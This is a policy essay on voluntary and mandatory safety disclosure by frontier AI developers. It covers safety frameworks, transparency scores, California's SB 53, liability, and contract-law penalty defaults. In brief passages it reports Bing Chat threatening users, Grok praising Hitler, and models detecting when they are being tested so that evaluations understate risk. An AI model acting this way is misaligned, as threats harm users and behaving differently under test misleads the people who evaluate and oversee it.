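At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France that month. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

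Twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that the other eight included the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Still, the pledge probably had some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline.

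Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria, many drawn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them low marks. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. Even when a commitment is precise, the company may not report its results. xAI's framework says a model it releases should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, but the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company did not say whether it had met this target.

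### Do safer developers disclose more?

Nobody can answer this from the two sets of scores, because both measure what companies publish rather than how safe their models are. The scores also differ on which companies are open. The table shows the six companies in both studies, plus xAI, which did not sign the White House commitments.

| Company | White House indicators met | Transparency Index 2025 | Framework by December 2025 |
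|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 41 | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | 14 | Yes |

The two studies share two authors and use similar methods, so most of the difference probably comes from what they count. A third of the Index covers data, computing and other inputs, and IBM discloses everything requested in that part. This information would be very useful to a buyer worried about copyright, but much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. IBM is also missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks for severe risks. It may have fewer dangerous capabilities to report, because it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and small, cheap models have fewer such capabilities.

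Testing for unraveling would require an independent measure of safety, such as the same dangerous-capability tests run by the same evaluator on every company's models. Researchers could then check whether the developers with the worst results had published the least. Grok 4 seems to fit the pattern, since an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler shortly before the launch and xAI had to apologise, but one company is weak evidence about an industry. Counting the alarming findings in system cards wouldn't work as a measure of safety, because a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes everything will report more of them than one that barely tests.

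The scores show that when companies withhold information, it is largely by choice. On each of the large topics concerning a model's inputs, at least one company disclosed nothing while another disclosed nearly everything. It is therefore hard to argue that disclosure on these topics is impossible, though it may well hurt OpenAI more than IBM.

### Customers and competitors

The missing cards did no obvious commercial damage. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, observed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system card but led the main Arena ranking by 40 points. Arena voters choose the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote each, so the missing card could hardly have affected their votes. The software developer Willison (2025) criticised xAI for mistakes that would lose the trust of people building on Grok, and added that Grok 4 also lacked a model card. This is one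 customer's complaint, not evidence about sales. Testing whether poor disclosure costs companies money would require comparing contracts won and lost by companies with and without good safety reports, and no such study seems to exist.

Some indirect evidence suggests that certain buyers reward openness. The four companies in the Index that sell mainly to businesses score 68 on average, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks more questions. This fits the theory that disclosure depends on buyers who care about the facts and can use them. But the first group has only four companies, and Amazon, the largest, scored just 39. For many of the topics on which companies are silent, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

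As competition grew, the number of published frameworks rose from one in September 2023 to twelve by the end of 2025, but several leading developers published system cards less punctually and fewer companies cooperated with the Index. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI said in the April 2025 revision of its framework that it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

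But in the same period, the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI and promised lighter regulation. A company that had published reports partly to please the federal government then had less reason to do so. Three editions of the Index and a handful of late cards are too little evidence to separate this effect from that of competition.

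### What the voluntary system achieved

The best argument for the voluntary system is that developers invented the documents that the law now requires. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how the Seoul commitments drew on these three frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 came later, and METR can print their clauses on risk thresholds beneath the matching passages from company policies. System cards have a similar history. A legislator who had tried to specify a safety framework or a system card in early 2023 would have had few examples to work from and might have required the wrong things.

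Companies could also revise their documents faster than a legislature could amend a statute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections in 2025 on harmful manipulation and on models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The same freedom let OpenAI drop persuasion from the risks it tests for before release, though it did so in a published document, where critics could see the change and object.

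Government pressure, as well as markets, led companies to disclose. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, so signatories knew that laws might follow. Governments organised both sets of pledges and set the Seoul deadline. This mixture of company initiative and official pressure worked best on companies that were already inclined to take part. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

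A law can require companies that withhold safety information to disclose it, and to publish the report when they release the model. It does less to prevent vague disclosures if, like SB 53, it lets developers choose their own thresholds.

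## Harm to outsiders, and the incentive to test

Companies in every industry keep some facts to themselves, and the law usually lets them. The argument for treating AI developers differently depends on who gets hurt:

1. A developer volunteers a fact if someone who can reward it wants to know.
2. Customers do most of the rewarding, and they pay for safety that protects them.
3. If a model contributes to a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from its developer.
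4. Customers' demand will therefore not draw out the facts that matter most for catastrophes.

The first two premises are only roughly true. Developers also want to please governments, investors and their own staff, and some customers will pay a little extra to protect strangers, as buyers of Fairtrade coffee do.

The third premise needs a qualification, because customers can be victims too. A hospital's staff can catch an engineered virus. But the hospital runs that risk whichever model it buys, since the danger comes from what a stranger does with the model. Suppose a model with a million customers has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. Even if the danger shrank in proportion to the number of customers, one customer's departure would reduce the expected harm by only $10 a year, spread over everyone who might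 have been a victim. The customer's share of that benefit is too small to justify reading a long system card.

The premise is false for many everyday risks, such as an AI agent deleting its buyer's files, and buyers have good reason to ask about those. So the argument supports mandatory disclosure of some facts about a model but not others. It also holds only if someone who receives the facts can use them.

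### Rules that nobody can sign away

Most rules of contract law are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Lawyers generally accept two justifications for a rule that the parties cannot escape, such as a mandate. One is to protect somebody inside the deal who cannot look after their own interests. Most American states, for example, do not let a tenant sign away the right to a habitable home. The other is to protect people outside the deal. Two companies cannot make a price-fixing agreement lawful by consenting to it, because their customers pay the higher prices.

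The first justification has some force for AI. Players in Jin and colleagues' experiment were too trusting when a sender stayed silent, and people choosing a chatbot may well make the same mistake. But banks, hospitals and governments also buy these models, and they have lawyers and can refuse to sign until they see test results. A standard format might be enough for them, and a bank that prefers a discount to a safety report could reasonably take the discount.

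That last option looks much worse once outsiders are at risk. If the report concerns a model's ability to help make a pathogen, the bank has accepted money to give up a report that would mostly have protected other people. Those people had no contract with the developer through which to ask for it, and no way to outbid the bank. Protecting outsiders is therefore the better justification for mandated disclosure in AI, and it applies even when the buyer is sophisticated, which the first justification does not. It fits California's SB 53 fairly well, since that law concerns catastrophic risks rather than problems like how often a chatbot gets facts wrong.

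Governments usually respond to third-party harm with more than disclosure rules. They cap or tax a factory's emissions, for example. SB 53 sets no such limit. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment, prescribe any tests, or stop a developer from releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. The vetoed SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that failed safety tests, and the paper calls the decision to drop this ban political rather than technical.

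### Evidence before regulation

Another, more principled reason to start with disclosure is that governments may not yet know what limits to set. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI rules should rest on empirical evidence and science. That same month he asked three academics to lead a study of how California should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the results the following June.

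They begin with the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international report on AI safety. If a government acts early, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, the harm may happen first. They propose that governments adopt policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful incidents. They also reject the idea that only past harm counts as evidence, observing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it could do extensive damage.

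Bommasani and colleagues support this with two historical examples. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on smoking, which left consumers with less choice, weakened the states' attempts to protect them and led to years of expensive litigation. Oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting important data in public. The researchers say they aren't attributing the same motives to AI companies. They also don't endorse any particular bill, though a California State Senate press release quoted their findings in support of SB 53.

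Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reach a similar conclusion from a more suspicious starting point. They object to calls for strong evidence before regulation, partly because AI companies control so much of the evidence. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues argue that governments that want policy based on evidence should start with rules that produce it. They criticise an earlier article co-written by Bommasani for demanding too much evidence, yet both groups support more disclosure. A duty to disclose facts commits a government to much less than a ban does and is easier to justify while the facts are uncertain.

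The evidence in the California report also shows why a developer might resist. To show that weapons risks had grown, Bommasani and colleagues relied heavily on the companies' own publications. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Developers that wrote informative system cards thus supplied much of the evidence for regulating the whole industry, while any that published nothing avoided adding to the case against themselves.

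The tobacco and oil companies had already done the research they kept quiet about. Their histories are good evidence for making companies reveal what they know, but weaker evidence about what companies will investigate once they expect to have to publish the results.

### Why not leave it to the courts?

The main objection to this argument is that outsiders can already sue. If a developer has to pay for the harm its model does to them, it has a reason to care about that harm whatever its customers think.

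In theory, liability can work very well. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes however careful it was, requiring disclosure makes no difference. Buyers don't need the information because they know they will be fully compensated. The firm uses it to set prices, charging more for a product that it expects to cost it more in damages, so buyers respond to the danger through the price. The victims in this model are the buyers, but if a firm had to compensate outsiders in full, the expected harm to them would also be part of its costs.

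In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that AI developers mostly face the negligence standard under American law, so they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and courts rarely add to the list. Most courts have also declined to treat software as a product, so the special rules for defective products generally don't cover it.

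Even under generous liability rules, a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to a $1 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would be well worth its cost to society. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit without removing it. Judges also sometimes cap liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair.

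The victim has to prove causation as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. If she does find out, the developer can argue that the criminal's act was unforeseeable and broke the chain of responsibility. American courts have disagreed about similar claims against gun manufacturers, and might disagree about AI developers too.

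Other harms are so dispersed that nobody sues. A model that helps someone interfere in an election may do great damage without injuring any one person enough to justify a lawsuit. When people do sue, a final judgment can take years or even decades, and most cases settle before a court rules on what the law requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of years in court can also frighten a company into behaving better. They conclude that liability should supplement regulation, and that regulation is probably the better choice if only one is possible.

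Liability works best when harms are common enough for courts to develop clear rules, small enough for the company to pay, and easy to trace. An AI agent wiping a customer's files would meet these conditions. Customers already ask about such risks, so liability is strongest in roughly the cases where market intervention is least needed.

Disclosure and liability also affect each other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that courts will struggle to assign responsibility when outsiders can't see how a company or its model works, so disclosure should make lawsuits easier to win. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says this helps responsible developers, who can use their records to show that they took care. Developers with something to hide will not welcome it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies that fear being sued over a cyberattack sometimes turn to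 lawyers before engineers, then bury the investigation's findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Casper and colleagues expect the same perverse incentive in AI unless the law requires developers to keep records.

A court might find a developer negligent for releasing a powerful model without checking how criminals could use it, so staying ignorant isn't a complete defence. But a developer that checks and gets an alarming result can no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable.

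### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A disclosure law, like the threat of a lawsuit, can discourage a company from testing, because the company would have to publish whatever it found. Dranove and Jin trace this idea to a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite, and illustrate it with a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A test costs 1 and would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer earns 100 if the model is untested, 110 if it can show that the model is safe, and 40 if the public learns that the model is dangerous.

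| What the developer does | Earnings if safe (80%) | Earnings if dangerous (20%) | Expected earnings after paying for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tests and hides a bad result | 110 | 100 | 107 |
| Tests and publishes any result | 110 | 40 | 95 |

If the law allows the developer to hide a bad result, the developer tests, because its payoff is 107 with testing and 100 without. If the law requires it to publish, the payoff from testing falls to 95, so it doesn't test. The publication rule was meant to inform the public about dangerous models, but without tests, nobody, including the developer, knows which models are dangerous, and the public also loses the good news about safe ones.

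The example assumes that the test is always right, that the developer cares only about earnings and must sell the model as it is, and that the government can tell whether a developer has hidden a result. It also assumes that buyers trust a silent developer enough to pay the full 100 for its model, even when it might be hiding something.

The cost of the test matters little. Even if the test were free, a developer that had to publish the result would expect to earn 96, less than the 100 it earns without testing. The remaining gap of 4 comes from the assumption that an untested model earns more than the average of what safe and dangerous models earn once people know which is which. This could happen because buyers underestimate the danger, or because a bad result brings lawsuits, delays and visits from regulators as well as lost sales. To persuade the developer to test, a government would have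 to pay it more than 5, five times the cost of the test.

### Suspicious buyers

A disclosure law can discourage testing even when buyers are not trusting. Suppose buyers assume that a silent developer has tested its model and found it dangerous, so a silent model earns 40. With no disclosure law, the developer tests and publishes any good result. A bad result earns it 40 whether or not it publishes, so its expected earnings are 95 if it tests and 40 if it does not. Now suppose the government requires developers to publish every result and enforces the rule well. Buyers can then safely take silence to mean that there was no test, so a silent model earns 100 and the developer stops testing. The developer is 5 better off because it can now prove that it has not tested, which it could not do before the law.

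This is why the cost of testing is secondary. Dranove and Jin describe Matthews and Postlewaite's result as one about costly information, but Bar-Gill and Porat note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017) that the result assumes testing is free.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing costs more for some firms than for others, so a firm with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never tested. Firms therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary. Buyers learn of more good results, but they also unknowingly buy some dangerous products and avoid some safe untested ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, but say they could not find a simple way to describe when each is.

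A law that reduces testing is not always harmful. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) found that sellers who may stay silent investigate too much, because some of the information they pay for only helps them get a better price. He also found that society is better off when sellers must disclose what they learn.

Bar-Gill and Porat show that Shavell's result depends on the seller and buyer knowing equally little at the start. They imagine a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. If she has to disclose a surveyor's report, she has a reason not to hire a surveyor, because buyers who don't know of her suspicion will treat the house as average. AI developers are often in her position. A developer may have seen how an earlier version of its model did before it formally tests whether the model can help with bioweapons, and the developers with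 the worst suspicions have the most to gain from skipping the test.

### When the victims are outsiders

These models all concern harm to buyers. If the danger falls on strangers and customers don't care about it, an AI model earns 100 whatever anyone finds out. Testing adds a cost of 1 and no revenue, so a developer interested only in money won't test under either rule. A disclosure law therefore can't reduce the commercial incentive to test, because there is none.

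Some developers do test for these dangers, out of conscience, fear of their own models or a wish to stay ahead of regulators. A disclosure law could discourage them. Suppose a test costs 1, and publishing a dangerous result would bring investigations and delays that cost the developer another 30. If the chance of a dangerous result is 20%, a duty to publish raises the expected cost of testing from 1 to 7. A cautious developer that valued the knowledge at 5 would run the test if it could keep the result private, but not if it had to publish.

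Polinsky and Shavell's main argument for voluntary disclosure applies only weakly to outsiders, because it depends on buyers making better choices when developers disclose more favorable test results. Someone at risk from an engineered virus gains nothing from learning that other models are safe. That person does benefit if a developer finds a problem through testing and fixes it without disclosing it, and these fixes are what outsiders lose when a disclosure law discourages testing.

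In the original example, the developer may also be willing to test if it can fix the problems it finds. Suppose it can make a dangerous model safe, prove it and then earn 110 like anyone else with a safe model. If the repair costs less than 45, the developer will test even though it has to publish the results. AI developers can often add safeguards or retrain a model, so mandatory disclosure should discourage testing most for problems they don't know how to solve, which are also the ones the government would most want to hear about.

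### Bigger fines

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also makes firms look for less information, so the best policy may tolerate some concealment.

The example with trusting buyers gives an extreme version of this result. If the expected fine for hiding a bad result (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is below 35, the developer tests and hides bad results. If it is above 35, the developer doesn't test. No fine leads the developer to both test and tell the public that its model is dangerous.

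California's maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, while the tipping point in the example is 35% of what an untested model earns. If fines were all that mattered, developers hiding bad results would be a bigger concern in California than developers refusing to test, but a developer caught concealing a serious danger would lose much more than the fine.

### Evidence from AI developers

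No published study seems to have measured whether disclosure laws reduce testing by AI developers. Researchers have mostly described the incentive to test less. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, notes that developers may want to understate what a model can do to meet regulatory standards, and that the major companies may therefore invest too little in finding hidden dangerous abilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a company could understate a model's abilities, such as skipping a relevant test, putting little effort into it or giving outside evaluators a weaker version of the model. The list comes from a set of open research questions and is not a record of what companies have done.

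Economists have begun to model how AI companies respond to safety rules in general. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. If the government sets a weak safety standard for the second company alone, the final product can end up less safe than with no standard at all. The paper's analysis doesn't include testing or disclosure, so it provides little evidence about whether SB 53 will backfire in this way.

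xAI's silence about its Grok 4 test results, at a time when no law required it to publish them, resembles the second row of the table. One could look for the third row by counting the dangerous-capability tests that developers ran on each model before and after SB 53 took effect. It would be hard to interpret the count, because the European rules had started five months earlier and more capable models need more tests anyway. A researcher would also need to know about tests that developers ran in private, which are precisely the ones they don't publish.

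Anthropic expects the opposite effect. According to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, the company supported the bill because, without a mandate, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A developer that publishes a frightening result may well lose business to a rival that keeps quiet, and requiring both to publish would remove that advantage. But this works only if the rival also has to test, because otherwise it can comply by having nothing to report.

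### A duty to test

If the law requires the developer in the example to both test and publish, the developer can no longer earn 100 by staying ignorant. It earns 95, and the public learns of every dangerous model. Testing 100 models like the one in the example would cost 100 in total and reveal about 20 dangerous ones. Leaving aside buyers' gains and losses, the duty is worth its cost if exposing each dangerous model prevents more than 5 in harm to outsiders. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find.

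They doubt that any government can. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier one or check how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI law that named particular tests would have similar gaps, which would grow as models acquired new abilities.

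The EU requires developers to assess serious risks, and SB 53 indirectly holds large developers to the tests they promise in their own frameworks. But a developer that fears the results can still avoid them by promising fewer tests in the next version of its framework. Outsiders can at least see what it removed.

Regulators can specify which tests a developer runs more easily than how much effort it puts into them. Effort affects the results because a tester who tries harder can often get a language model to do more. A developer could spend an afternoon asking a model for help with a pathogen, get nothing useful and truthfully report that it found no danger. Bommasani and colleagues add that models can often detect when they are being tested, so even an honest test may underestimate the risk. A duty to test therefore requires someone other than the developer to judge whether the testing was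 adequate.

Governments can also leave testing optional but make skipping it less profitable. In the example, the developer tests and publishes if an untested model earns less than 95, so a rule that cut the earnings of untested models by a little more than 5 would be enough. The government would not have to know in advance what a good test is, provided it could recognise one when the developer produced it.

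## Penalty default rules in contract law

Contract law has some rules that penalize silence without requiring anybody to speak. These penalty defaults are a type of default rule, and courts use default rules to fill gaps in contracts. For example, if a contract of sale does not say when the buyer must pay, American courts make payment due on delivery. A seller willing to wait 90 days can write that into the contract instead, which a mandatory rule would not allow.

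Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, recalls that scholars first assumed the best default was whatever the parties would have written for themselves. Such a default saves the parties the trouble of writing it down. Even on this view, the rule that suits most contracts isn't always the best default. Schwartz and Scott (2016) imagine an industry in which two-thirds of contracts would gain 100 each from one rule and the other third would gain 220 each from another. The minority's rule is better because it produces a total gain of 220 for every three contracts, compared with 200 under the majority's rule.

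In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default that one party does not want, which they called a penalty default. If that party knows something the other doesn't, it has to reveal that information to negotiate a different term. In a simple version, both parties dislike the default. For example, American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract for goods that doesn't state a quantity, rather than guess at a reasonable one, so buyers and sellers state the quantity.

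### The miller and the carrier

The standard example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. When the crankshaft at Hadley's mill broke, he hired Baxendale, a carrier, to take it to a manufacturer that needed it as a model for the replacement. The delivery was late, and the mill shut down for five days (Geis 2005, *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*). Hadley sued for the lost profits, but the court refused to award them. It held that someone who breaks a contract owes damages for the losses that usually follow, plus any unusual losses that both sides had in mind when they made the contract. Baxendale could not reasonably have foreseen that a late shaft would stop the mill.

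Suppose each delivery has a 10% chance of being late, and the carrier can eliminate that risk by spending 5. An ordinary miller has a spare shaft and would lose 10 from a delay. A special miller has no spare and would lose 100. The expected loss is 1 for an ordinary miller and 10 for a special one, so prevention is worth buying only for the special miller. One miller in five is special, but the carrier can't tell which, and competition keeps its charges down to its costs.

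If the carrier has to compensate every loss in full and all the millers stay silent, its average expected cost is 2.8 per delivery. That is less than the 5 it would cost to protect a delivery, so the carrier protects none and adds 2.8 to every bill. A special miller that identified itself would get protection but pay 5 for it. It does better by staying silent, paying 2.8 and collecting full compensation if the shaft is late. The ordinary millers subsidise it, since each of them pays 2.8 to cover an expected loss of 1.

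Now suppose the carrier owes at most 10 unless the miller has warned it of a larger loss. The carrier's charge to a silent miller drops to 1, but a special miller that stays silent bears 90 of its own loss whenever the shaft is late, which costs it another 9 on average.

| Expected cost to the miller | Full compensation | Unusual losses denied unless disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary miller, silent | 2.8 | 1 |
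| Special miller, silent | 2.8 | 10 |
| Special miller, speaks up | 5 | 5 |

The special miller speaks up, and the carrier makes sure the miller's shaft arrives on time. For every five millers, the total cost of delays and prevention falls from 14 to 9.

The older approach, which fills gaps in a contract with the terms the parties would have chosen, would have compensated Hadley for his loss. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, explains that a fully informed miller and carrier would have agreed on full compensation because it gives the carrier a reason to take care. The court's rule draws out information because millers with unusually high losses want terms other than the default, which gives them a reason to tell the carrier about those losses.

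The penalty doesn't have to be as harsh as possible. When disclosure costs nothing, the special miller in the example would still identify itself even if the carrier owed up to 72 in damages without a warning. In Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Number 3* (2006), Oren Bar-Gill calculated that when disclosure costs little, the best limit on damages is well above the average buyer's loss.

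### When the rule works

The example meets four conditions:

- one side knows a useful fact that the other does not
- it keeps quiet because silence pays
- it can speak cheaply
- the penalty hurts the side that knows

A penalty default encourages disclosure only from parties who know the rule. A miller who would suffer unusually large losses from a delay, but doesn't know about *Hadley v Baxendale*, won't warn the carrier and won't be compensated for those unusual losses. Large AI developers employ plenty of lawyers, so they should rarely stay silent because they don't know the law.

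In the example, speaking is worthwhile if it costs less than 5, the difference between 10 and 5 in the table. That cost can include more than paperwork. Schwartz and Scott note that a buyer who asks for an unusually extensive warranty may look careless, and that a seller with market power can charge more once it knows how much a buyer needs the product. A carrier with no competitors could charge the special miller almost 10 for protection that costs 5, leaving almost no benefit from speaking.

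Full compensation can draw out the same information if speaking costs very little. At a cost of 1, an ordinary miller would pay 2 in total instead of 2.8 if it announced that it was ordinary and accepted a limit of 10 on its compensation. Once all the ordinary millers had spoken, the carrier would know that the silent ones were special. This is unraveling again, but it requires four millers in five to speak, compared with one in five under the *Hadley* rule. At a cost of 2, no miller speaks under full compensation, while the special millers still speak under the *Hadley* rule.

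The last condition fails if the informed side can pass the penalty on. Courts tend to read ambiguous insurance policies against the insurers that wrote them, which ought to make insurers write clearly. But *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) finds this incentive "anemic", because insurers don't mind a penalty that hits their competitors equally and that policyholders pay. Boardman expects the same problem in standard-form consumer contracts. AI developers that all faced the same liability to customers might likewise raise their prices and disclose nothing.

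The informed side may also escape the penalty without disclosing what it knows. Under American sales law, a seller implicitly promises that goods are of ordinary quality, but can avoid this by selling them "with all faults". The buyer then learns that the seller won't pay for faults, but not what the faults are. Schwartz and Scott report that manufacturers routinely disclaimed liability for their customers' knock-on losses from the 1930s onwards. Ayres calls the rules for opting out of a default "altering rules", and some that he proposes require the parties to write more clearly. A penalty default would inform a hospital about an AI model's faults only if the developer had to list them to escape liability for them.

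### Do penalty defaults exist?

Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, rejected penalty default rules as a description of the law. Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied with dozens of applications from law and scholarship. The first was a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so a lender who wants to charge more has to say so.

Schwartz and Scott think Ayres's definition of a penalty default is too broad. Any default conveys some information when a party changes it, so almost every default could count as one. They would keep the term for rules that draw out facts that help the parties perform the contract more efficiently, such as which shaft the carrier needs to deliver urgently.

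Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Under the Wisconsin rule, a borrower learns what is in the contract, while under the *Hadley* rule, a carrier learns something about the miller. Adler treats both kinds of disclosure as possible aims of a penalty default. A borrower who learns the interest rate can look for a cheaper loan, which is valuable even if the lender does nothing differently. Schwartz and Scott themselves call courts' refusal to enforce contracts that lack essential terms "information-forcing." The claim that contract law contains no such rules therefore seems too strong.

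Their more serious objection is that lawmakers rarely know enough to design a good penalty default. Small changes to the example show why. Suppose half of the millers are special and speaking costs 4.5. Under full compensation, the average expected loss is 5.5, so the carrier protects everyone, at a cost of 10 for every two millers. Under the *Hadley* rule, the special miller still speaks up, because speaking and protection together cost 9.5, less than the expected loss of 10. The carrier protects only that miller, and the total for the two, including the cost of speaking, is 10.5, so the rule prompts disclosure as intended but leaves the millers worse off. Adler credits this point to the economists Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, who also found that full compensation is the better rule when speaking is too expensive for anyone, because it makes carriers take account of large losses as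 well as ordinary ones.

Schwartz and Scott mainly criticise the committees of lawyers and professors who draft model rules for the whole American economy and can't hold hearings or commission studies. They accept that narrower rules are easier to get right. Their objection applies less strongly to a legislature writing a rule for one industry, because it can gather evidence first. The legislature would still need a rough idea of how many firms have something to hide and what disclosing it would cost them.

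Parties may also disclose their potential losses without a penalty. Schwartz and Scott describe a scheme proposed by the economist Eric Maskin, in which carriers compensate every shipper in full but give a small discount to any shipper who states how much it would lose. A miller with unusually high losses can disclose them without paying more, since the discounted price is the same for all. The carrier then knows which shippers to protect. Schwartz and Scott ask whether the scheme would still work if proving losses were costly, since a discount of 0.1 would not persuade a miller to spend 2 on proof.

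### Uncertain losses

Adler objects that the usual model treats losses as certain once a delay happens. In reality, a delay may not hurt a miller, and some millers are more likely to be hurt than others. A miller that asks for extra cover reveals that it is also more likely to make ordinary claims, so the carrier charges more to cover those too. The miller may therefore prefer to stay silent even if speaking is free.

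Suppose the carrier now owes at most 50 without a warning. Delay is still 10% likely and prevention still costs 5. An ordinary miller usually has a spare shaft and loses 50 in only one delay out of ten, so its expected loss is 0.5. A special miller never has a spare and loses 70 in every delay, so its expected loss is 7 and prevention is worth the 5. But if one miller in five is special and all millers stay silent, the carrier charges each of them only 1.4. The special miller pays this and bears the uncompensated 20 itself, which adds 2 to its expected cost. The total of 3.4 is less than the 5 it would pay if it spoke up, so it stays silent and the carrier doesn't take a precaution that would have been worthwhile.

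Adler extends the argument to a party that is likely to cause harm it won't pay for, and writes that such a party "would not freely confess this trait". An AI developer with a dangerous model and limited assets could be in this position. If it would lose most of its customers by admitting the danger, it may well accept a bad contract term rather than disclose.

In a short follow-up, *Hadley reprise*, Adler reports that Ayres and Gertner, and Bebchuk and Shavell, accepted the central point but replied that such silence isn't inevitable or necessarily common. Adler agreed, and claimed only that penalty defaults are efficient in fewer circumstances than people had thought.

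Posner had doubted that anyone could collect the data to show how common those circumstances are. Geis later used marketing research on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a slice of pound cake and an ergonomic pen to estimate how much buyers' valuations varied. He then simulated the *Hadley* rule and full compensation many times with different assumptions about the other costs. The *Hadley* rule did better for all three products.

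Geis's result doesn't hold if high-value buyers are much more likely to suffer unusual losses (essentially Adler's case), if speaking up costs them much more, or if low-value buyers get most of the benefit from better precautions. Geis also assumed perfect competition. The study involved cake, and a missing slice seldom shuts down a business, so it is better evidence that researchers can test the theory than that the rule suits complicated products.

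### Fines and mandates

A fine for hiding information also discourages silence, but the state has to find out that a miller faced unusual losses, then prove that the miller knew this and kept quiet. Under the *Hadley* rule, the carrier can refuse to pay for an unusual loss that nobody mentioned, so a miller that wants the money has to come forward with the evidence. An ordinary miller can stay silent without breaking any law or losing anything.

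Under a plain mandate, all five millers would have to report their likely losses. If each report cost 1, they would spend 5 in total to tell the carrier what it could have learned from one special miller for 1. A mandate also removes the option of staying silent and accepting the worse term, an option that does little harm when a miller risks only its own profits. Under California's SB 53, for example, a large developer can't skip its transparency report by giving its customers a better warranty.

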